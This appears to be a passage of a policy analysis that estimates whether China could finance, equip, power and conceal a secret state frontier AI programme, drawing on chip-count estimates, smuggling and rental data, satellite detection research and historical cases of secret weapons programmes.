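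Civilian budgets have more room for such spending. The IMF estimates that financing vehicles spent 7.1 trillion yuan on infrastructure outside the official budget in 2025. One year of the larger site at American prices would cost about 2% of that. About a decade ago, a fund with central and local money put a similar amount, around 150 billion yuan, into Guizhou, a poor mountainous province. Most of it went to data storage and cloud computing, and it produced little.

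A secret national programme would still be harder to hide in local finance than in central science and defence budgets, which involve fewer people and publish less detail. Local financing vehicles sell bonds and have creditors, and outsiders have used their accounts to estimate debts that Beijing doesn't recognise.

These gaps aren't evidence of a programme, because they also cover ordinary police pay, pensions and roads.

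### How much the debt argument proves

Debt does not rule out a hidden programme. States much poorer than China have paid for secret weapons programmes. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, about a decade after a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs while under international sanctions. President F. W. de Klerk, who revealed them in 1993, said the programme had cost less than 800 million rand, about $250 million at the time. China also built its first atomic bomb when it was far poorer than it is now.

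Those countries had an easier task financially in one respect, because a poor state can stop once it has a few bombs, while a frontier AI programme has to keep buying new chips. The Soviet Union's attempt to match American military power is a closer comparison. The Soviets kept up for decades, but the CIA estimated that their military took 15 to 17% of the country's output in the 1980s.

China is far from that burden, but the cost of a frontier programme could grow quickly. If it started at $23 billion a year and doubled every two years, it would reach $184 billion a year after six years, or about 0.9% of China's current GDP and more than two-thirds of the 2025 defence budget. Beijing might still pay, but it would have to give up so much else that many officials would notice.

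A larger programme would also be harder to justify politically. China's leaders have resisted spending much more on households and the property market. The IMF recommends central government support worth 5% of GDP to protect people who paid for unfinished homes, more than ten times the annual cost of the most expensive site in the table. The leadership could pay for a secret laboratory without reopening the argument over that spending, particularly if few people knew about it. At $95 billion a year, the programme would start to compete for money with warships, missiles and bank rescues, and its supporters would have to defend it against powerful rivals inside the state.

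China's debt is therefore weak evidence against a small or medium-sized programme. It is stronger evidence against one that tries to match the largest American companies year after year, and stronger still if Wright is right about China's finances. For now, the state could pay for a million H100e more easily than it could obtain the chips.

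## Whether China has the chips for a hidden programme

Estimates of China's AI chips are so rough that a secret cluster of 100,000 to 200,000 H100e could exist without leaving a noticeable gap in the totals. A cluster of a million H100e would be much harder to reconcile with the estimates, because in early 2026 it would have needed more than half of the AI computing power inside the country.

### Counting the chips

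In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to Chinese users. The two authors worked separately and compared results only after finishing. One of the estimates, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips by how China got them. Zakaria converted each chip model to H100e by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| How China got the chips | H100e | 90% range |
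|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. About half of it comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. This conversion undervalues the H20 for running finished models, which it does well and for which it has fast memory. It is still a reasonable guide to how little the chip adds to training.

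China looks much stronger by number of chips than by computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measured computing power instead. It found that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's total and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

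Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made by Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip division came next with roughly 70,000. Zakaria could take many of these numbers from company reports, though he doubts that the chips always reach their advertised speed.

For smuggled and rented chips, he had to rely on simulations, which draw each uncertain quantity at random thousands of times and record the spread of results. One piece of news could change the results substantially. After American prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

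### Counting the work

For ChinaTalk's second count, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need to run its AI services. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000.

He treated training separately, because a training cluster runs at full capacity for weeks and then stops. He estimates that Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training and research. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% efficiency provides about 2,336 hours, so this work needs 128,000 H100e. That brings the minimum to about 558,000 H100e.

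Corvino estimated China's total chip stock from this minimum by assuming that only 20% of the chips are working at any moment. The rest would be in transit, waiting for installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

The match is weak evidence because it depends on the 20% figure, which Corvino took from conversations and other people's estimates. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

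He also seems to count idle time twice. His minimum of 558,000 already includes idle chips, since he divided by 55% to get it. About 271,000 chips are working at an average moment, 237,000 on services and 34,000 on training. If those are 20% of the stock, the stock is about 1.4 million, half of Zakaria's figure. Corvino may be using "working" more loosely, for example to mean any chip assigned to a job, but then 20% looks very low.

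Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a secret cluster. Corvino counted known kinds of work and allowed 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure he is least confident in. The 2.2 million H100e that his method treats as inactive could include a secret cluster training a model around the clock without changing his result.

### How large a secret cluster could be

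Rented chips are in other countries, so a programme inside China would have to use the other 1.8 million H100e in Zakaria's count. A cluster of 100,000 would use 5.5% of them, and one of 200,000 would use 11%. The range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million, so no one could find a cluster of either size by looking for missing chips.

Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS analysis, makes the best case for taking this possibility seriously. He argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. He thinks China could already build and conceal a cluster of 100,000 processors, as large as xAI's in Memphis was at the time. He is right that concentration matters more than national totals, and the chip counts support his claim that China could build a cluster of that size.

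But American sites have grown since. The campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is meant to hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 Nvidia B300 processors, or about 700,000 H100e. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, although not all in one place.

A secret cluster of 200,000 H100e would still be large by Chinese standards. DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in May 2026. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If so, Anthropic's 1.2 million H100e implies about 75,000 for a leading Chinese laboratory. Matching the best public American models would take at least four times that, or 300,000 H100e, even with distillation. So a cluster small enough to be missed in the count might produce a better model than DeepSeek's, but probably not one better than the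 leading American models.

A secret cluster of a million H100e would have left 800,000 in the country for everyone else. The known companies could still have had enough computing power in total, because they also rented about a million H100e abroad and Corvino's minimum for all known work is 558,000. But a frontier programme needs the fastest chips. All of China's H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), smuggled chips and Huawei 910Cs in Zakaria's count add up to just under 1.1 million H100e.

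The programme would therefore have taken nearly all the good chips in China, but companies clearly have some of them. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that it trained its V3 model on H800s. So a cluster of this size would have to consist largely of chips that Zakaria didn't count. Even if smuggling was at the top of his range, the state would need almost all of the roughly 900,000 extra H100e in China.

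ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does to make up for weaker chips, which is difficult while they compete so hard.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates more smuggling than Zakaria does. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about as much as xAI had then.

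Epoch made the estimate in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100 chips went missing or left the legal supply chain. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Alibaba backed, for about 111,000. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to 530,000, assuming that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling.

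The other method multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Epoch's final figure combines the two sets of simulations. It is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both build on a CNAS study of smuggling in 2024.

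The detection rate is the weakest point. Epoch borrowed it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Chips that a state agency smuggled for its own use might well be detected less often than chips that dealers offered for sale.

Most known smuggling looks commercial. Selling banned chips isn't illegal inside China, and reporters found dozens of dealers offering them. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. A secret laboratory would probably avoid such dealers and arrange its own imports, perhaps through the spy agency's chip campaign. Epoch assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, which would be roughly 120,000 H100e. Ordinary companies presumably import some of those, but smuggling on this scale could supply a small secret cluster.

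Such a cluster would be awkward to maintain. Chips fail, and Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled ones. He leaves open how well other engineers could repair them.

### Why memory and yield limit Chinese chips

A hidden programme might use Chinese-made chips instead of smuggled ones. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek's founder said four of Huawei's 950 chips would match one Nvidia GB300, which makes a 950 equivalent to a little over half an H100. The whole year's output would therefore equal about 420,000 H100s.

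A million H100e would take about 1.8 million of these chips, more than two years of production at that rate. The chips cost a little over 80,000 yuan each, so the total would be about 140 billion yuan ($21 billion). The central government could afford that, but Huawei couldn't deliver the chips without turning away Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have already placed orders.

Huawei's output is limited partly by yield, the share of a factory's chips that work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, had a yield below 50%, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC on a similar process. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it needs extra exposures, and each one is another chance to ruin the chip.

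Huawei's 910C chip combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. At SMIC's 50% yield, 50 of every 100 dies work, enough for 25 chips. At TSMC's 90% yield, 100 dies would be enough for 45 chips, so SMIC needs almost twice as much factory capacity for the same output.

Huawei has also relied on TSMC for much of its silicon. Shell companies ordered dies on Huawei's behalf after American controls banned the trade, and TSMC shipped more than 2 million of them, according to estimates that Blablová and Rahman cite. Zakaria counts 600,000 910Bs with one die each and 650,000 910Cs with two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Most of the chips he lists as Chinese-made could therefore contain Taiwanese silicon. Huawei can't easily repeat the purchase because TSMC has stopped shipping to the firm that placed the orders.

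The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without it, even a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The United States bars the three main producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, from selling HBM to China. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is reportedly producing early batches of one type but has not finished testing the process.

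Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by buying foreign HBM on the grey market, according to CNews, a Russian technology site summarising a Reuters report. They pay more for it, and world prices have been rising too. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for its 950DT chip, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, a smaller rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

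Each AI chip needs both processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei has enough processors for a million chips but enough memory for half a million, it can finish only half a million. A secret stock of processors, or a secret factory making them, would therefore be of little use to a hidden programme without a matching supply of HBM. According to the Russian site ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships, and names memory as the main obstacle.

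Huawei says it designs its own HBM but won't say who makes it, so outsiders can't put a firm ceiling on Chinese production. The unnamed supplier might be a secret project like the chipmaking machine in Shenzhen, which would fit the view that China keeps only its supporting work secret. But if the supplier were producing far more than outsiders know, it would be odd for Huawei to raise prices and for its competitors to keep buying foreign memory at a premium.

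### Chips rented abroad

Estimates of the compute China rents vary even more than estimates of smuggled compute. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure counts every chip that cloud companies could have rented to anyone after supplying the American laboratories, so it is a maximum. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower one.

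Much of this renting is done openly. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese company to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also found that at least 11 Chinese organisations with state links had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

In April Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. His colleagues have since moved away from that view. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. It cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. They can get Blackwells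 only by renting or smuggling them, so the later view seems right.

The American rule of November 2026 is meant to end most of this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The law firm WilmerHale's guide *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, the exporter must assume a violation. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports.

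The rule has gaps. It exempts chips used only to recommend products or content. ByteDance runs such systems for TikTok and is probably the biggest customer at the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, in The Straits Times, points out that Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States. WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has legal authority for every part of the rule, because the department had earlier asked Congress to pass a law giving it that power. ChinaTalk is more concerned about whether officials will enforce the rule.

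Rented chips would be a poor basis for a secret programme because a foreign government can cut off access with a new rule. Chinese companies that lose rented chips will look for replacements in China, where they would compete with a secret laboratory for the same supply.

If officials enforce the rule, it will also test whether China has a large uncounted stock of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of the rented compute the rule removes would set back China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If Chinese companies lost most of their rented chips but soon had as much compute as before, with no visible source, outsiders would have good reason to suspect an uncounted stock.

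### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 a South China Morning Post article suggested that such a stock already existed. The article, which The Star reprinted as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), cited unnamed experts on a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing power.

The claim used a public number. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, gave a figure of 1,882 exaflops for China's "intelligent computing power" at a press conference on 21 April. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The article divided Zhang's figure by the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That total must have been about 0.3 exaflops to give a ratio of 6,000.

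The two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). Scientists simulating a nuclear explosion or the weather need great precision, so the Top500 tests machines with 64-bit numbers. AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer, and chips can do these simpler calculations much faster. An H100 does about 15 times as many 16-bit calculations a second as 64-bit ones. Zhang's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

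According to the article itself, Zhang's figure would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops on the Top500's measure. That correction reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 750.

The rest of the difference comes from machines the Top500 leaves out. It ranks only machines whose owners submit results, and Chinese owners have stopped submitting their best ones. Most commercial AI data centres, in any country, have never appeared on it. Google has about 5 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, or some 4,900 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 2,700 times the listed speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the ranking. A large gap between estimated computing power and the Top500 figures is therefore not in itself evidence of a secret programme.

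China probably has some powerful supercomputers that it no longer reports. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the Top500, thinks so. But the thousandfold gap in the headline comes from comparing all the AI chips the government says the country has with a short list of scientific computers.

The same mistake can make China look weaker than it is. Harithas compared an official Chinese target of 300 exaflops with 8,840 exaflops at the leading American laboratories, a ratio of about 30 to 1. He counted each H100 as 4 petaflops, its advertised maximum in 8-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 delivers about one petaflop. If the Chinese target was for 16-bit arithmetic, the true ratio was about 7 to 1.

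### Checking the official figures

The official figures, once converted, are a useful check on the chip counts. China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) at the end of 2025, according to a report summarised on the website of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade. Blablová and Rahman's table lists the H100 at 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, just under one petaflop. The conversions below assume that the government used 16-bit arithmetic for all its figures, as it did in March.

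| Date | Official capacity | Equivalent in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.9 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops | 2.6 million |

The September figure comes from the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. It is close to the 2,577 exaflops that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

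Zakaria counts 1.8 million H100e of chips inside China, about 200,000 more than the official figure for the end of 2025. Without smuggled chips, which data centres might not report, his count would be 1.4 million, about 200,000 less than the official figure. This rough agreement is better evidence than the match between ChinaTalk's two articles, because the government didn't have to guess how many chips were idle. But a ministry would presumably leave a secret cluster out of its statistics, and the difference of 200,000 H100e is as large as the small cluster that the chip counts can't rule out.

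The gap had widened by late 2026. In October the Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including about a million rented abroad, according to ServerNews. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, a million more than the official figure for September.

Smuggled chips would account for about 660,000 of that million, on Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025, if data centres don't report them. Smugglers have presumably brought in more since, and some other chips will have reached China without yet being switched on. The whole gap could be a secret cluster only if the official figure included every smuggled chip in use and every chip delivered were running. A secret cluster of a few hundred thousand H100e would require neither assumption.

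## Whether the site and its staff could stay unnoticed

A secret Chinese site of a million H100e would need as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so satellites would almost certainly photograph it. Working out what it was for would be harder, because China has hundreds of ordinary data centres. A site of 100,000 H100e might escape notice altogether.

### What a training site gives away

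*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). That matches the servers' rated power, so cooling would add to it. Colossus, the company xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 processors and a power supply of about 300 MW, or 150 MW per 100,000 processors.

The table scales up the 130 MW figure. The comparison with homes assumes that the average person in China uses about 1,060 kilowatt-hours a year at home.

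| Size of site | Power for the servers | People in China whose homes use as much | Comparable power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 1 million | Reactors of a large aircraft carrier |
| 500,000 H100s | 650 MW | 5 million | One unit of a large coal power station |
| 1 million H100s | 1,300 MW | 11 million | One large nuclear reactor |

These figures depend a good deal on the choice of chip. Nvidia's newer B300 servers draw about 14 kilowatts each, so the roughly 5,600 needed to provide 100,000 H100e would draw a little under 80 MW. Huawei's less efficient systems would probably need at least 160 MW for the same computing power.

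Even the largest site wouldn't show up in national electricity statistics, because it would use about 11 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.1% of China's consumption. The local grid company would certainly notice, because it would have to build substations and lines for a customer as big as a city. A site with its own generators could avoid this. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors as evidence that a state could produce that much power covertly, but the state would then have to hide the power station as well.

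Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. If a site of 100,000 H100s removed all of that heat by evaporating water, it would use about 4,600 tonnes a day, almost enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. The largest site would need ten times as much. Putting the computers underground would hide the halls, but the site would still have to release the same amount of heat.

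Construction would also attract attention, since a big data centre needs thousands of builders, as well as transformers, cables and backup generators. China makes most of the electrical equipment itself, so foreign sales records would show little of it and are more likely to show foreign chips and memory.

### What satellites can find

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The main clue is cooling equipment. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container.

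The 10 MW threshold is based on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones.

However, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), warns that analysts may not be able to find even very large data centres unless they already know where to look, because the buildings can look ordinary. Some have their chillers indoors or their power stations elsewhere.

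Both could be right, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than searching a country for one. If a program examined 50,000 large industrial buildings in China and wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to check 500 false leads. An intelligence agency could do that, but a small research group would struggle.

Correctly identifying a building as an AI data centre may not show whether it belongs to a hidden state programme. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, counts more than 250 AI data centres in the network China is building. A photograph of one doesn't show the chips inside or the model they are training.

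Satellite images are better for tracking construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete, but FAS found that images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Images taken during construction can also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold. Photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, although the company had applied to run only 15.

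Thermal cameras could help show whether a site is running, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out individual buildings.

### Underground and dispersed sites

Most research on detection assumes a treaty under which countries accept inspections. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining intelligence gathering with compulsory reporting and surprise visits. China has accepted no such treaty, so foreign governments have to rely on methods that work without its help.

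| Method | Usable now without China's help? | Underground site | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Yes | Show digging, entrances and equipment on the surface | Weak below about 10 MW |
| Thermal images | Yes | May show where heat comes out | Weak, because many buildings give off similar heat |
| Underground sensing | Already in use for other purposes | Can find the tunnels but not their purpose | Little use |
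| Power-grid analysis | Only partly; detailed records belong to the grid companies | Works if the site uses the grid | Each site resembles an ordinary customer |
| Money and supplier records | Yes, mainly for foreign purchases | Unaffected by depth | Harder, because orders are smaller |
| Human sources | Yes | Unaffected by depth | More people know, but each may know less |
| Intercepted communications | Already in use; success rate unknown | Unaffected by depth | More traffic between sites to intercept |

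Scher and Thiergart rate satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), treating satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods and calling the effectiveness of national intelligence unclear. Their caution seems right for a state that is trying to hide something, because a method that an agency can feasibly use may still fail.

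Using several detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites have a 50% chance of exposing a site's purpose, human sources 40% and purchase records 30%. If the three are independent, all of them fail in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of cases, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. They may not be independent, because a convincing commercial cover would mislead both someone looking at photographs and someone reading invoices.

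Spreading the work over many sites would weaken most of these methods. This used to be impractical because the chips training a model have to exchange so much data. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind technique that cut the bandwidth needed between sites about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart think groups of about 5,000 chips could eventually carry out a large training run together, and they recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. But a large programme would then need dozens of sites, each with its own staff, deliveries and repairs.

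Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. Matching the best public American models would take the equivalent of at least 300,000. A site that could plausibly stay hidden is therefore probably too small to match them, unless its researchers have a much more efficient method than anyone else.

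### How often people talk

Human sources can reveal a site's purpose as well as its location. Their usefulness depends on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to talk, and evidence from two past programmes suggests that it can vary widely.

Biopreparat was a Soviet network of civilian-looking institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. It began in 1974 and employed tens of thousands of people at its height, but no senior insider described it to Western governments until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. If it employed an average of 20,000 people over those 15 years, it had one serious leak in 300,000 person-years. The secret project to build a chipmaking machine in Shenzhen leaked much faster. If it employed an average of 3,000 people from 2019 to 2025, it had one leak in about 18,000 person-years.

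The table applies both rates to a secret AI programme that has run for three years.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak at the Soviet rate | Chance of a leak at the Shenzhen rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 81% |

Each rate comes from a single case and a guess about staff numbers. The Shenzhen rate is probably too high for secret projects in general, because that project is known only through a leak. The Soviet rate is probably too low for modern China, where engineers have worked abroad and carry phones. The research staff of a secret laboratory could still plausibly keep quiet for three years. Many of the builders and technicians at a large site would not need to know its purpose, as at Oak Ridge.

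### How long other secrets lasted

Leading fission researchers began holding back papers in 1940. By early 1942, less than two years later, Georgy Flyorov had noticed the gap in foreign physics journals while looking for reactions to his own work on uranium, and inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb. Soviet spies in Britain had reported on Allied bomb research some months before he wrote to Stalin, so his inference confirmed what Soviet intelligence already had reason to believe.

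In 2021 outside analysts used commercial satellite images to make a similar discovery in China. Decker Eveleth, then a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. A few weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of FAS found a second silo field near Hami. The US military's Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

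| Secret work | Began | Discovered or revealed | Time | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos near Hami | About March 2021 | July 2021 | 5 months | Satellite images |
| Silos near Yumen | About March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months | Satellite images |
| Allied fission research | Silence from 1940 | Early 1942 | Under 2 years | Missing journal articles |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside |
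| Biopreparat | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years | A defector |
| China's underground 816 plant | 1967 | 2002 | 35 years | China declassified it |

The last date is when the public learned of the site. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The 816 plant was a plutonium complex that some 60,000 people helped dig into a mountain near Chongqing. China abandoned it in 1984, before it was finished.

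The sites discovered quickly were missile silos, which stood in a regular grid in open desert, many under identical domes. The Syrian reactor and Biopreparat stayed hidden much longer because their buildings looked like something else. A secret data centre would be more like Biopreparat, since its equipment has so many civilian uses.

A Chinese programme that began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would now be about four years old. Syria hid a reactor for longer than that, so the lack of a discovery does not prove that no programme exists. But Syria had to hide one building that hardly changed, whereas a frontier AI programme would have had to install new chips and expand at least once in that time.

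### Are China's AI researchers disappearing?

Flyorov would find plenty of published research on Chinese AI today. DeepSeek's technical reports list their authors and mark those who have left the company. In September 2025 *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, with Liang Wenfeng among the authors. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu also still describe their models in detail.

Well-known researchers also change jobs publicly. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's models, moved to the phone and car maker Xiaomi to lead its AI work. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025, and Lin Junyang announced in March 2026 that he was leaving Alibaba's Qwen team. The state also let the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot start those companies in 2023, when it would have wanted them for a crash programme if ChatGPT had alarmed it.

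This is good evidence against a programme that draws on China's best-known researchers, but much weaker evidence against one staffed by graduates who never became known. If Chinese researchers did stop publishing, their silence would also be harder to interpret than that of physicists in 1940, because AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold research and the physicists had none. OpenAI, for example, withheld most technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety.

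China restricts travel by some people who work in AI. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

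These measures show that Beijing regards such people and their knowledge as strategic assets, but not that the people are working on a secret project. The Manus case concerned the sale of a company, and many Chinese local governments collect the passports of ordinary teachers and officials. The restrictions are at least as consistent with an open national drive as with a hidden programme. Stronger evidence would be a group of leading researchers who left their companies, stopped publishing and took no known job, but no such group has come to public attention.

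Chinese military researchers use American models as well as DeepSeek's. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026) reported that some had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence. Like the army's tenders for DeepSeek systems, this is only weak evidence against a secret state model.

### What governments have said

American agencies have not publicly accused China of running a hidden frontier AI programme. In its March *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and said China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The assessment attributes China's progress in spreading AI to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Its sections on AI and China do not mention a secret effort to train frontier models.

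The US Defense Department's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), came out in December 2025. Its executive summary lists military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles among the technologies that China is developing faster, but doesn't mention a hidden frontier programme. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) highlighted the department's view that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI. Much of the department's report covers events in 2024, so it would be a poor guide to anything that began later.

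British officials have also concentrated on models they can test. The AI Security Institute's estimates of how far China lags, and its joint tests of Kimi K3 with the Americans, concern products that anyone can obtain, so they cannot show what China might be keeping back.

Public silence is weak evidence that no hidden data centre exists, because describing one could reveal which satellite, spy or intercepted message had exposed it. The threat assessment offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". It also focuses on threats expected within about a year, so it might leave out a programme that was still far from producing a useful model.

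The omission is still some evidence against a secret Chinese AI programme, because the same assessment discusses other countries' secret weapons. It reports that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and that China probably has chemical and biological warfare capabilities. Officials who want tighter export controls or more money for American AI would also have a reason to publicise such a programme. In November 2026 foreign officials told reporters about the Chinese spy agency's chip team, presumably also a sensitive subject, but none of them is known to have described a secret laboratory using the chips.
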